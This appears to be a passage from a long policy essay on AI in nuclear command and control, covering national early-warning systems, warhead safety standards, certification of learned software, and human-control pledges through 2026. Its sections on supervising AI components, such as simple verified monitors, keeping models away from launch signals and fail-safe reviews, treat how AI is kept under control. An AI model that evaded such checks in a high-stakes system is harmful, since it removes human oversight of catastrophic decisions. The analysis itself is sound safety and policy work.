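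Russia's warning system is better documented. Its last Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working in 2014, and for more than a year it had none that could detect a missile launch. It launched six replacements, called Tundra, between 2015 and 2022, but outside observers doubt that all of them still work. A ring of modern Voronezh radars covers the approaches to the country. A state that depends mainly on radars gets its warning several minutes later than one with good satellites, and can't check radar data against satellite data.

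In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged one of Russia's Voronezh radars, near Armavir in the south of the country. Ukraine may have thought the radar could track Ukrainian missiles, but Russia also uses it to detect nuclear attack. Moscow did not treat the raid as the start of a nuclear war, though it might have seen a similar raid by the United States very differently.

Russian commanders say that their newer automated command equipment can send orders directly to individual launchers and quickly retarget missiles. Fixed rules would be enough for both tasks. The equipment speeds up the delivery of an order that someone has already given, whereas Perimeter is supposed to make an order possible after the leaders are dead. Soviet leaders had the chance to install an automatic trigger and apparently refused, so Perimeter and the Poseidon torpedo are weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made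 by outsiders, that Russia will hand launch decisions to AI.

### China

In November 2025, China's government published a white paper on arms control that calls for better early warning, command and control, and "rapid response". It also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Gebara told Congress that China is shifting toward launch on warning, or "early-warning counterstrike". The two positions are compatible in principle, since China would be answering an attack already under way, but if the alarm were false, China would unknowingly be the first to use nuclear weapons.

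The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, gives the most specific evidence of China's ability to launch on warning. According to the report, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre gets the alert within three to four minutes. China also has large ground radars that could confirm the attack. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training site, which they would need to do to launch on warning. Gebara adds that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews don't have to fuel before firing.

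A missile from the American Midwest would take about 30 minutes to reach China. If the alert arrived after four minutes, and sending the order and firing took three, as in the United States, Chinese leaders would have up to 23 minutes to assess the attack and decide how to respond. They would have far less time if the missile came from a submarine in the western Pacific. China's satellites, silos and drills show that it is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but not how its leaders would use that ability, and its policy is secret.

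China's warning satellites are also new, and Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet ones in 1983 partly because they were new. It is hard to judge from outside whether a Chinese officer would feel free to report such a doubt. In 2023 Beijing replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, amid what looked like a corruption investigation. Research that Saalman cites suggests that a nuclear order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the usual joint commands. That would save time and reduce the number of people the leadership has to trust.

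Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would reduce nuclear risks. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about one another. But reconnaissance good enough to reassure one government may also show it where the other's mobile launchers are. The report's answer was that a state can restore its confidence by hardening its silos. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgements. Other Chinese writers fear that AI will weaken deterrence, speed up escalation and make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

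Saalman also lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI to improve situational awareness. This is the public evidence closest to China's nuclear command, but it does not show what the software does. Chinese technical journals cover American projects extensively, so they are better evidence of Chinese specialists' concerns than of what China has installed.

### India and Pakistan

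India and Pakistan have very little time to detect an attack. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path over a distance R arrives after √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 600 kilometres that gives 350 seconds, and the engine burn adds about a minute. Even if either country could send an order and fire in three minutes, it would have about four minutes to detect the attack, assess it and decide what to do. Neither is known to have satellites that detect missile launches, so part of that time would pass before radar detected the missile.

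Faster software could save a minute at most, so neither country can base its security on launching before impact. For decades neither needed to launch quickly, and both are believed to have kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. Separate storage strongly protected against an accidental or unauthorised launch, because several organisations had to cooperate before a weapon was usable.

India is giving up some of that protection. Its newer Agni missiles travel in sealed canisters that can hold them with their warheads already attached. Submarines on patrol also have to carry complete weapons, since nobody can deliver the warheads later. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute think India may now keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. India is making these changes partly because it wants missiles that can reach Chinese cities and survive a Chinese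 attack.

Pakistan has developed a short-range missile, Nasr, to stop an Indian armoured advance. Its range is roughly 60 kilometres, so it would have to move close to the fighting, where Indian forces could overrun it or cut its communications. Pakistani officials insist that control would stay with the National Command Authority. In a war, however, they would have to choose between losing the missiles and giving local commanders more freedom to fire them.

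In March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan's air force tracked it but did not retaliate, and India acknowledged the accident only two days later. An inquiry blamed officers for departing from procedure, and India dismissed three of them. Because Pakistan's sensors had correctly detected a missile from India, software programmed to answer any confirmed missile with another would have started a conflict even if it had worked perfectly.

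The war of May 2025 increased the pressure on Pakistan's command system. Indian missiles struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after the nuclear arsenal. India may have been aiming only at the base, but Pakistani planners still have to consider whether their command could survive a strike on the headquarters.

There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan uses AI in nuclear command. In 2018 an Indian defence ministry task force on AI included nuclear warfare in a list of subjects without giving details. Saalman found AI in the production of India's Agni and Prithvi missiles, in the system that manages machinery on new warships, and in surveillance drones. Pakistan's air force opened an AI research centre in 2020 but has not publicly linked it to nuclear weapons.

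### North Korea's law of 2022

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. The law also provides that, if a hostile attack endangers the system that commands the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" could mean that a machine fires the missiles, or that officers already have orders to fire in those circumstances without further permission, which is called predelegation. The second reading fits the text better. The law refers to an operational plan, and elsewhere to a command organisation that helps Kim carry out his decisions, but it does not mention sensors or computers. Someone would also have to judge whether the command system was "in danger", which is much harder to program than a test for a nuclear explosion.

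State media have given only hints since then. In March 2023 they showed Kim inspecting "Nuclear Trigger", an integrated system for managing nuclear weapons, and in April 2024 they reported a drill in which rocket launchers used it. Neither report described a launch without human orders. Kim may want the wording to stay vague, because fear of an automatic launch system could deter an attack on him whether or not one exists.

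North Korea fears a strike on its leadership because South Korea openly plans one if the North uses nuclear weapons. A ballistic missile could reach Pyongyang from near Seoul in about four minutes, and North Korea has no warning satellites, so Kim might learn of an attack only when it hit. Gebara says that statements by senior North Koreans suggest the country might use nuclear weapons "at any stage of a crisis or conflict".

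Predelegation would also be risky for Kim, because a general given the means to launch after Kim's death could use them without orders while Kim was still alive. Kim could keep the codes or warheads from his generals until a crisis, but a surprise attack might then kill him before he released them.

### Britain, France and Israel

Britain always tries to keep at least one missile submarine hidden at sea, so it does not need to fire on warning. It gets much of its warning data from the United States and shares data from the radar at Fylingdales. Its armed forces plan to link sensors and conventional weapons through an AI-assisted "targeting web" by 2027, but the government has not said that the network will carry nuclear orders. France relies on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and only its president can order a nuclear strike. In October 2025 France and Germany agreed to develop a shared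 early-warning network of satellites and radars. France has a defence AI agency and a classified supercomputer for military work, but no public evidence connects either to nuclear command. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. It has excellent missile-warning radars and uses AI to select conventional targets, but outsiders know almost nothing about how its leaders would order a nuclear strike or what software would assist them.

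### Who has most reason to automate

In 2019 Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that countries are more likely to accept risky automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, make a separate argument that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Both motives should be strongest in a weak state, whose weapons are easier to destroy and whose threats against a much stronger enemy may sound suicidal. The pressures on each state differ a good deal, though:

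| State | Forces most likely to survive an attack | Warning sensors | Possible time from launch to impact | Who controls the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines | Satellites and radars | 15 to 30 minutes | The president; crews hold complete weapons |
| Russia | Submarines and mobile launchers | Radars and a few satellites | 15 to 30 minutes | Centralised, with Perimeter as a backup |
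| China | Mobile launchers, and increasingly submarines | New satellites and radars | About 30 minutes from American silos, less from submarines | Highly centralised under the party leadership |
| India | Mobile launchers and a few submarines | Radars | About 7 minutes from Pakistan, longer from most of China | A political council |
| Pakistan | Mobile launchers | Radars | About 7 minutes | A council in which the military is very influential |
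| North Korea | Mobile launchers and tunnels | A few radars | About 4 minutes | Kim, perhaps with orders in case of his death |

The public record does not support the claim that weaker states automate the most. The United States has the most documented automation, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter when it was one of the two strongest nuclear powers. But the record is biased, because the United States publishes budgets and testimony and North Korea does not. An automatic system in Pakistan or North Korea could easily have stayed secret.

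Automating the assessment of an attack is different from automating the response. Assessment takes satellites, radars, large amounts of data and years of testing, so rich states do most of it. Automating the response is more dangerous, but it can take as little as a timer and a radio link, so weak states can afford it more easily than automated assessment.

Distrust of subordinates could push a leader toward automating nuclear launch or away from it. A dictator who fears his generals might prefer a machine that can't join a coup. But engineers would have to build the machine and someone would have to maintain it and switch it on, so he would be trusting a smaller group with even more power. If the machine fired whenever it lost contact with him, a failed radio link during an attempted coup could start a nuclear war.

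A small arsenal does not by itself create a need for automation. Britain has far fewer weapons than Russia and as few as one submarine at sea, but an enemy would struggle to find that submarine, so Britain can leave its decision on whether to retaliate in a letter in a safe. Pakistan can move its launchers around and add communication links. For most small nuclear states, hiding the weapons and agreeing on who takes over if the leader dies would do more for deterrence than an automatic trigger.

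North Korea comes closest to fitting the claim. Its enemies plan to kill its leader, who would have very little warning of an attack and has good reason to fear his own officers. It would also have the least reliable information for triggering an automatic strike. Perimeter checked for nuclear explosions, whereas North Korea's 2022 law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. A conventional air raid on a bunker, or perhaps a hack that cut the links to it, might meet that condition before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

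## Judging whether an AI component is safe enough

Under North Korea's law, a conventional air raid might be enough to set off a nuclear strike. American warhead designers have spent decades on the similar problem of ensuring that a crash or fire cannot reproduce the conditions for a detonation. Their standards include numerical limits, so they are a useful starting point for judging AI in nuclear command.

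### How a warhead survives a crash

In early nuclear bombs, the nuclear material stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s designers sealed the material inside, and switches had to keep electricity away from the detonators instead. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. As Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014), a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear detonation.

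In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set limits that remain essentially the same today. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions
- 1 in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire

The first limit applies to each weapon, so a stockpile of 4,000 could have a total lifetime risk of 1 in 250,000 and still comply.

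Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, doubted that existing designs met these limits. When they tested components in fires and other harsh conditions, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They displayed the results in a "burned board room" for visiting officials.

They then redesigned the weapons around three principles, which Donnell (2011) defines in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*. Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a detonation with barriers that keep out electricity and other energy. Incompatibility means that only a signal unlike anything an accident would produce can open the barriers. Inoperability means that an essential part breaks, permanently and predictably, before the barriers do.

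A strong link is a switch, built into the barrier, that blocks the firing energy until it receives the right signal. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the two strong links in a missile warhead to vault doors. A weak link is an essential part that stops working at a temperature well below what would destroy the barrier. As a fire heats the warhead, the weak link fails first, so the weapon no longer works by the time stray electricity could reach the detonators. The designers only have to predict which part will fail first, not the course of the fire.

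The signal that opens a strong link is called a unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a path through a maze with no way back. The strong link receives a series of two-way choices, and a single wrong choice locks it. If an accident produced choices at random, it would get 24 in a row right about once in 17 million tries. But accidents are not random, since a damaged wire may repeat the same pulse. Engineers therefore choose patterns that such faults are even less likely to produce than random choices would be.

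The pattern is usually not secret, so it does not protect against a thief. Coded locks called permissive action links guard against deliberate misuse, as does the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other.

### Three billion tests

A device that fails each test with probability p will pass N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit, testers need enough trials that a device exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, which is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 1 in a billion, they would need 3 billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one per second. They would have to crash or burn 3 million warheads to demonstrate the accident limit for warheads in the same way.

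Donnell concludes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". Sandia instead requires at least three independent safety subsystems. If three subsystems each fail 1 time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. Testers could be 95% confident that all three met their 1-in-1,000 targets after about 4,100 failure-free trials of each, or 12,000 in total. As with warning sensors, a shared weakness would raise the combined failure rate. If 1 accident in 100,000 destroyed all three subsystems at once, the combined rate would be at least 1 in 100,000.

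*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion about software, finding that statistical methods would require impossible amounts of testing. Their paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that using several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because no experiment can show that they fail independently at such low rates. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites evidence from the nuclear industry that the main shared danger in digital controls is a fault present in every identical copy. Different designs are still worth having because they reduce that danger, but engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates as if the designs failed independently.

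Machine learning makes testing harder still. Littlewood and Wright, who study software reliability, write that safety-critical software must usually complete a fixed number of trials without a failure, on inputs that resemble those in real use. After a failure, developers must find and remove the fault before starting a new test. A fault in a learned model rarely has a single location, so developers often retrain the model, which may change its answers to inputs it handled correctly before. Realistic test inputs are also hard to produce, because nobody knows what the inputs would look like in a nuclear attack.

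### Keeping the learned part away from the trigger

If testing cannot show that a learned component almost never fails, designers can try to ensure that its failure alone cannot cause a catastrophe. Mueller and colleagues point out that the cables and computers that carry a unique signal do not need to be proven safe in an accident, as long as none of them stores the signal. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies similar reasoning to software. A component that only passes on an encrypted command, and cannot decrypt or usefully alter it, has no effect on the command's safety.

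General Neuman's idea of using AI to route messages to the forces could meet that test. A routing program that never held the authentication codes could not create a valid launch order, however badly it failed, but it could still lose one. The Air Force manual treats a lost launch signal as a reliability problem, but a lost command to make a weapon safe as a safety problem. A system that used AI for routing would therefore need a separate, simpler channel for commands to make weapons safe.

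Another approach is for a simple program to supervise a complicated one. *GURU* describes the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified program may control an aircraft until the aircraft approaches the limits of safe flight, when a verified program takes over. The Air Force manual suggests a small device that would disable a weapon's critical functions if the main processor stopped sending it a "keep alive" message. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on.

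A warhead can always default to doing nothing, but a warning system has no equivalent safe default. Although reporting no attack is correct when an alarm is false, it could be disastrous when an attack is real. A safety standard for warning systems would therefore need separate limits on false alarms and missed attacks, and tightening either limit makes the other harder to meet.

Weaver thinks that command and control could use more fail-safe features to minimise false positives, as long as legitimate messages still get through. In warning software, one such feature would be a rule that an AI model can move a suspicious track up an operator's list, but never delete a track or confirm an attack. If the model missed a missile, operators would still have the data they would have had without the model. Its false alarms would distract operators, which could become dangerous if there were many.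 The rule would also give up much of the benefit of the Space Force's track filter. A compromise would be to keep the tracks the filter rejects and have a second team check samples of them.

### Would a neural network pass certification?

The Air Force manual shows how far AI is from the standards for nuclear weapons software. Auditors must be able to read and understand all the source code, and the software may not modify its own instructions. At the strictest level, an organisation with independent management, funding and technical work looks for errors and sabotage. Launching or releasing a weapon must take two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident. Designers should avoid any system that automatically prepares a weapon unless a person intervenes. By that standard, the Soviet timer that would have launched command rockets unless ordered to stop would have been unacceptable.

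A neural network could meet some of these rules. If its developers froze it after training, it would not modify itself, and they could make it give the same output for the same input. But its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values that no auditor can read as instructions, so it would probably need an exemption before it could handle any signal that arms or launches a weapon.

The manual provides less assurance about software that gives advice. It covers programs that handle data used to target, arm, launch, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon, but it exempts aircraft mission-planning software on the grounds that a person enters the target data and so supplies the human intent. That intent would still count as human if the planning software had misled the person. Other rules may cover warning and advisory software, but a standard focused on signals to weapons would not have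 caught the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship.

It also doesn't address whether an order is wise. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes three kinds of safeguards: those that authenticate orders, those that limit the damage from one compromised part, and those that check the decision at the top. Torges argues that commanders readily accept the first two because they protect the commanders' control, but often resist the third because it constrains them. The American system fits this pattern. It has detailed procedures for authenticating launch orders, but the president needs nobody's agreement to give one.

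### Risk frameworks and fail-safe reviews

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 specialists, some of them from government. According to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing AI in nuclear command. The Federation recommended comparing each proposed use with alternatives that don't involve AI, including changes in doctrine. Software meant to give a president more time would do poorly in that comparison, because giving up launch on warning would provide far more time.

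A memo published by the same organisation, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, proposes that STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration and three Pentagon offices write a common set of tests. The tests would measure, among other things, how often a model invents facts when working with realistic military data, some of which might be highly sensitive. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would then put the framework into practice.

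The memo doesn't propose a minimum standard for approval, and STRATCOM would be helping to judge software it wants to use. Warhead safety follows a stricter rule. Sandia National Laboratories gives its independent assessors separate funding and management, and Donnell writes that the designers alone must prove a design safe while everyone else challenges it. An AI framework could adopt that arrangement fairly easily.

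It would also have to define what it was rating. The memo counts early warning among the high-stakes uses, but the 2025 workshop listed it among the low-stakes ones. The workshop's participants were probably thinking of older rule-based programs, which suggests that a rating for a task means little unless it specifies the type of software. A second meeting in February 2026 sorted uses of AI into eight categories, from research and maintenance to directing the forces. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warns of "function creep", in which software approved for a safe job gradually comes to be used for a riskier one. To prevent this, each approval could cover one version of a program in one job, and lapse when either changed.

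Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of the whole system for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI. Williams argues that AI may invalidate the assumptions behind earlier reviews that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that testing can validate new technology.

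Such a review could find dangers that component tests would miss, such as three staffs relying on the same language model to brief the president. But suppliers may update their software many times between reviews. Governments would also keep most of the findings secret, so a good result would do little to reassure an adversary.

### Does AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Most specialists expect AI to have both good and bad effects, but disagree about which will be greater. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in 2019 that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They also warned that uncrewed nuclear weapons and fighting at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. In 2024 Scharre and Depp also saw both opportunities and risks, and urged nuclear states to commit to human control. When they revisited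 the article in June 2026, they reported modest progress on such commitments, particularly China's agreement with the United States in November 2024, but said much work remained. They added that the Pentagon was still making progress in some areas, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

Shanahan is more cautious. Better models weaken some of his objections, such as the one about brittleness, but not his warning about epistemic capture, because people rely more on a tool that is usually right.

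*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic, though it discusses AI throughout the military, not just in nuclear command. It argues that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces and help destroy command systems, and that a race to develop it would leave less time to manage the danger. Even a program that found submarines perfectly, and so passed every reliability test, could make war more likely.

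A 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler helps to separate these effects. It uses a fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. For a war between the United States and Russia that begins with a false alarm, the main factors are how often serious false alarms occur, how likely leaders are to launch in response, and whether the countries are already in a crisis.

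Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs every two years and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch. The annual risk of a launch caused by a false alarm is 1 in 2,000. If AI halves the number of alarms, the risk falls to 1 in 4,000. But if leaders also trust the remaining alarms more, so that each has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to a launch, the risk rises to 1 in 1,600. A command could measure the drop in false alarms within a few years, but it has no direct way to measure the change in the chance that one leads to a launch, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm.

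The risk of such a war is very uncertain. The 2013 model's 90% range for the annual chance ran from about 0.001% to 7%, which is too wide to show whether a change had halved or doubled the true risk. Onderco and Zutt instead surveyed experts about new technologies and nuclear security in 2021, drawing on what they called the wisdom of the crowd. Pooling opinions can cancel out individual errors but not errors that most experts share, and the experts have no past nuclear wars to learn from. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a broad review, still lists the lack of probabilistic estimates as a gap.

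Even with better estimates, people would still disagree about whether a component is safe enough, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. Let F be the harm from launching in response to a false alarm, and M the extra harm from failing to launch before a real attack lands. If the probability that the attack is real is p, launching does less expected harm than waiting only if p is greater than F/(F + M). Suppose two advisers agree that p is 70%. The first considers the two harms equal, so the threshold is 50% and he favours launching, while the second considers a mistaken launch 99 times as harmful, which raises the threshold to 99%, and favours waiting.

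Part of the disagreement about M is factual, since M is small if enough submarines would survive to retaliate later. The main disputes divide roughly as follows:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a filter discard real missile launches? | Factual | Tests on recorded launches, though not on a mass attack |
| Do officers check less when the software is usually right? | Factual | Simulator exercises with planted errors |
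| Does faster analysis give leaders more time, or speed up the crisis? | Factual | Exercises, in part; some of the 2025 workshop's participants expected each result |
| How much deterrence would a state lose by waiting for impact? | Factual, but mostly untestable | Better intelligence on how an adversary would calculate |
| How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack? | Value judgement | A political decision |
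| Is a higher risk of accidental war worth a lower risk of deliberate attack? | Value judgement | A political decision |

Officials have made such a judgement about warheads before. According to Weaver, an early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Walske's later limits were far stricter. Publishing limits for a warning system would be harder, because an adversary could exploit a stated tolerance for missed attacks. A government could still set its limits in secret and have independent assessors check the software against them.

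## Keeping humans in control: definitions, pledges and proposed bans

Governments have promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but they don't negotiate in public over how many false alarms a warning system may produce. The promise is easy to make partly because "control" has several meanings, some of which would permit almost everything that worries specialists.

### What counts as control

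A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, only the second kind of system would launch.

Neither term covers what the person knows or how long they have to think. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, during the debate about autonomous weapons, to fill that gap. States have never agreed on a definition, but most versions require that the person has enough information and time to judge, can refuse, and can be held responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test with two conditions, neither of which is met just by having a person press a button. First, the system's behaviour must follow the reasons that matter to the people in charge, so that it would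 act differently if those reasons no longer applied. Second, someone who understands the system must be responsible for what it does.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "human control". American diplomats have argued that "control" wrongly suggests that a person must direct every step.

Three cases show how much depends on the definition.

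In one scenario, software reports an attack and recommends a response, and a leader approves it two minutes later. The leader is in the loop, but whether that control is meaningful depends less on the two minutes than on what happened before them. Two minutes could be enough for a real decision if the leader has rehearsed the procedure, knows that radar has confirmed the satellite data, and has the option to wait. But a leader who is seeing the options for the first time, and whose advisers all relied on the same software, would mostly be approving its recommendation. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people in that position often follow wrong advice.

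In the second case, an officer relays an order after software has checked its codes. The officer is also in the loop, because nothing is launched until they act, but they know only that the order is authentic. Launch systems are supposed to work this way, so that relay officers don't each reconsider the decision. Control lies with whoever gave the order, which could be the president or a program following a stored plan. If it was a program, the officer may be the only person involved, and a valid code is no evidence that the decision was sound. Counting the people in a chain of command therefore proves little about human control, since a chain with ten relay officers might not include anyone who made the decision.

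In the third case, a leader switches on automatic retaliation in advance. Nobody is in the loop when the missiles launch. The leader is on the loop while alive and able to send a stop order, but the system is meant for when the leader no longer can. The leader has arguably made the decision already, as a British prime minister does when writing a letter of last resort, but a submarine commander still has to confirm that the government is gone. An automatic system would respond to its sensors even if there had been no enemy attack, which was the leader's reason for retaliating. It therefore fails the philosophers' first condition, though it meets the second because the leader is responsible. Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, seems to fall between the second and third cases, because officers in a bunker had some part in the launch.

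### The pledges of 2022 to 2025

In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in every step that is essential to informing a government's decision about using nuclear weapons or to carrying that decision out. That October the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

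"Informing" is the most demanding word in both texts because it extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and briefings that lead to it. Read literally, it could cover the Space Force's filter for false missile tracks, which would discard data before a person had seen it. But the review doesn't define which actions are "critical", so an official could reasonably argue that filtering out false tracks isn't one of them. The joint paper is also looser than the review, since a person who only supervises is arguably "involved".

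Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. The word "political" matters because it specifies which humans must have control. The other promises are compatible with predelegation, since a general given launch authority in advance is also human.

These are all statements of policy, which a later government can drop without telling anyone. American officials also had difficulty getting other governments to adopt the nuclear sentence. They included it in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the version that dozens of governments endorsed that November omitted it.

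The best-known pledge came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and each endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Both governments published the pledge. It is narrower than the American pledge of 2022 because it covers only the decision, so software could still detect the attack, write the briefing, rank the options and transmit the order.

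MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the pledge was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, so neither gave anything up by making the pledge. That makes the pledge more believable, but it also means it probably changed little about how either government behaved.

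On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December by a similar margin. The non-binding resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI, and for nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions about nuclear use by themselves.

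The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution. The United States had promised three years earlier to keep a human in the loop and had repeated the core of that promise with China, so its vote was not an endorsement of letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The objections were probably to other parts of the resolution, which covers the whole command system instead of the launch decision alone, asks for published doctrine on a subject that governments keep secret, and would give states without nuclear weapons a say in setting the terms. Supporters can answer that a published policy is the least a nuclear state owes to countries that would suffer from its mistakes, and that it need not reveal how any system works.

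Russia's position is less explicit than the American one. Its published doctrine leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president, which implies a human decision, but it doesn't mention AI. This is compatible with the third case, since the president could switch on the automatic system. Russia has also voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in general, arguing that existing international law is enough. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited Russia and China to match the 2022 pledge. China did so that year, but Russia did not.

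The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026 was an obvious place to seek a one-sentence commitment on AI from all five nuclear states that the treaty recognises. Agreement was difficult, however, because these conferences decide by consensus. Those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, the second because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left, so even a consensus would not have covered the states with the least time to respond to an attack. A joint declaration issued by the American, Russian and Chinese leaders six months later did not mention any commitment on AI from the conference.

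### What was agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026. News reports of these meetings conflate several understandings that differ considerably in content and in how well the public record supports them.

China's official list of the September understandings, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House used nearly the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that it called the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. That article's headline compares the channel to a nuclear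 hotline, but the similarity is in form, and the Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in an item about Iran.

Neither government's sentence defines an "AI incident". A channel could help if, for example, an AI agent got into the other side's military network and its owners wanted to explain that they had not sent it. It would have been less useful in the spring of 2026, when a chatbot's mistake led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship, because the officials did not yet know that AI was the cause. The military memorandum might matter more, since officers can use a general crisis line before anyone knows what went wrong. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

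The Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on much thinner evidence. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites neither a text nor a Chinese official. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

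Bessent also described the scope in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first description would cover a Phalanx gun firing at an incoming missile, while the second probably would not. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is obviously a major military action, so the understanding should include it. However, "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who relays a validated order is involved, and arguably so is a leader who turned on an automatic system the week before.

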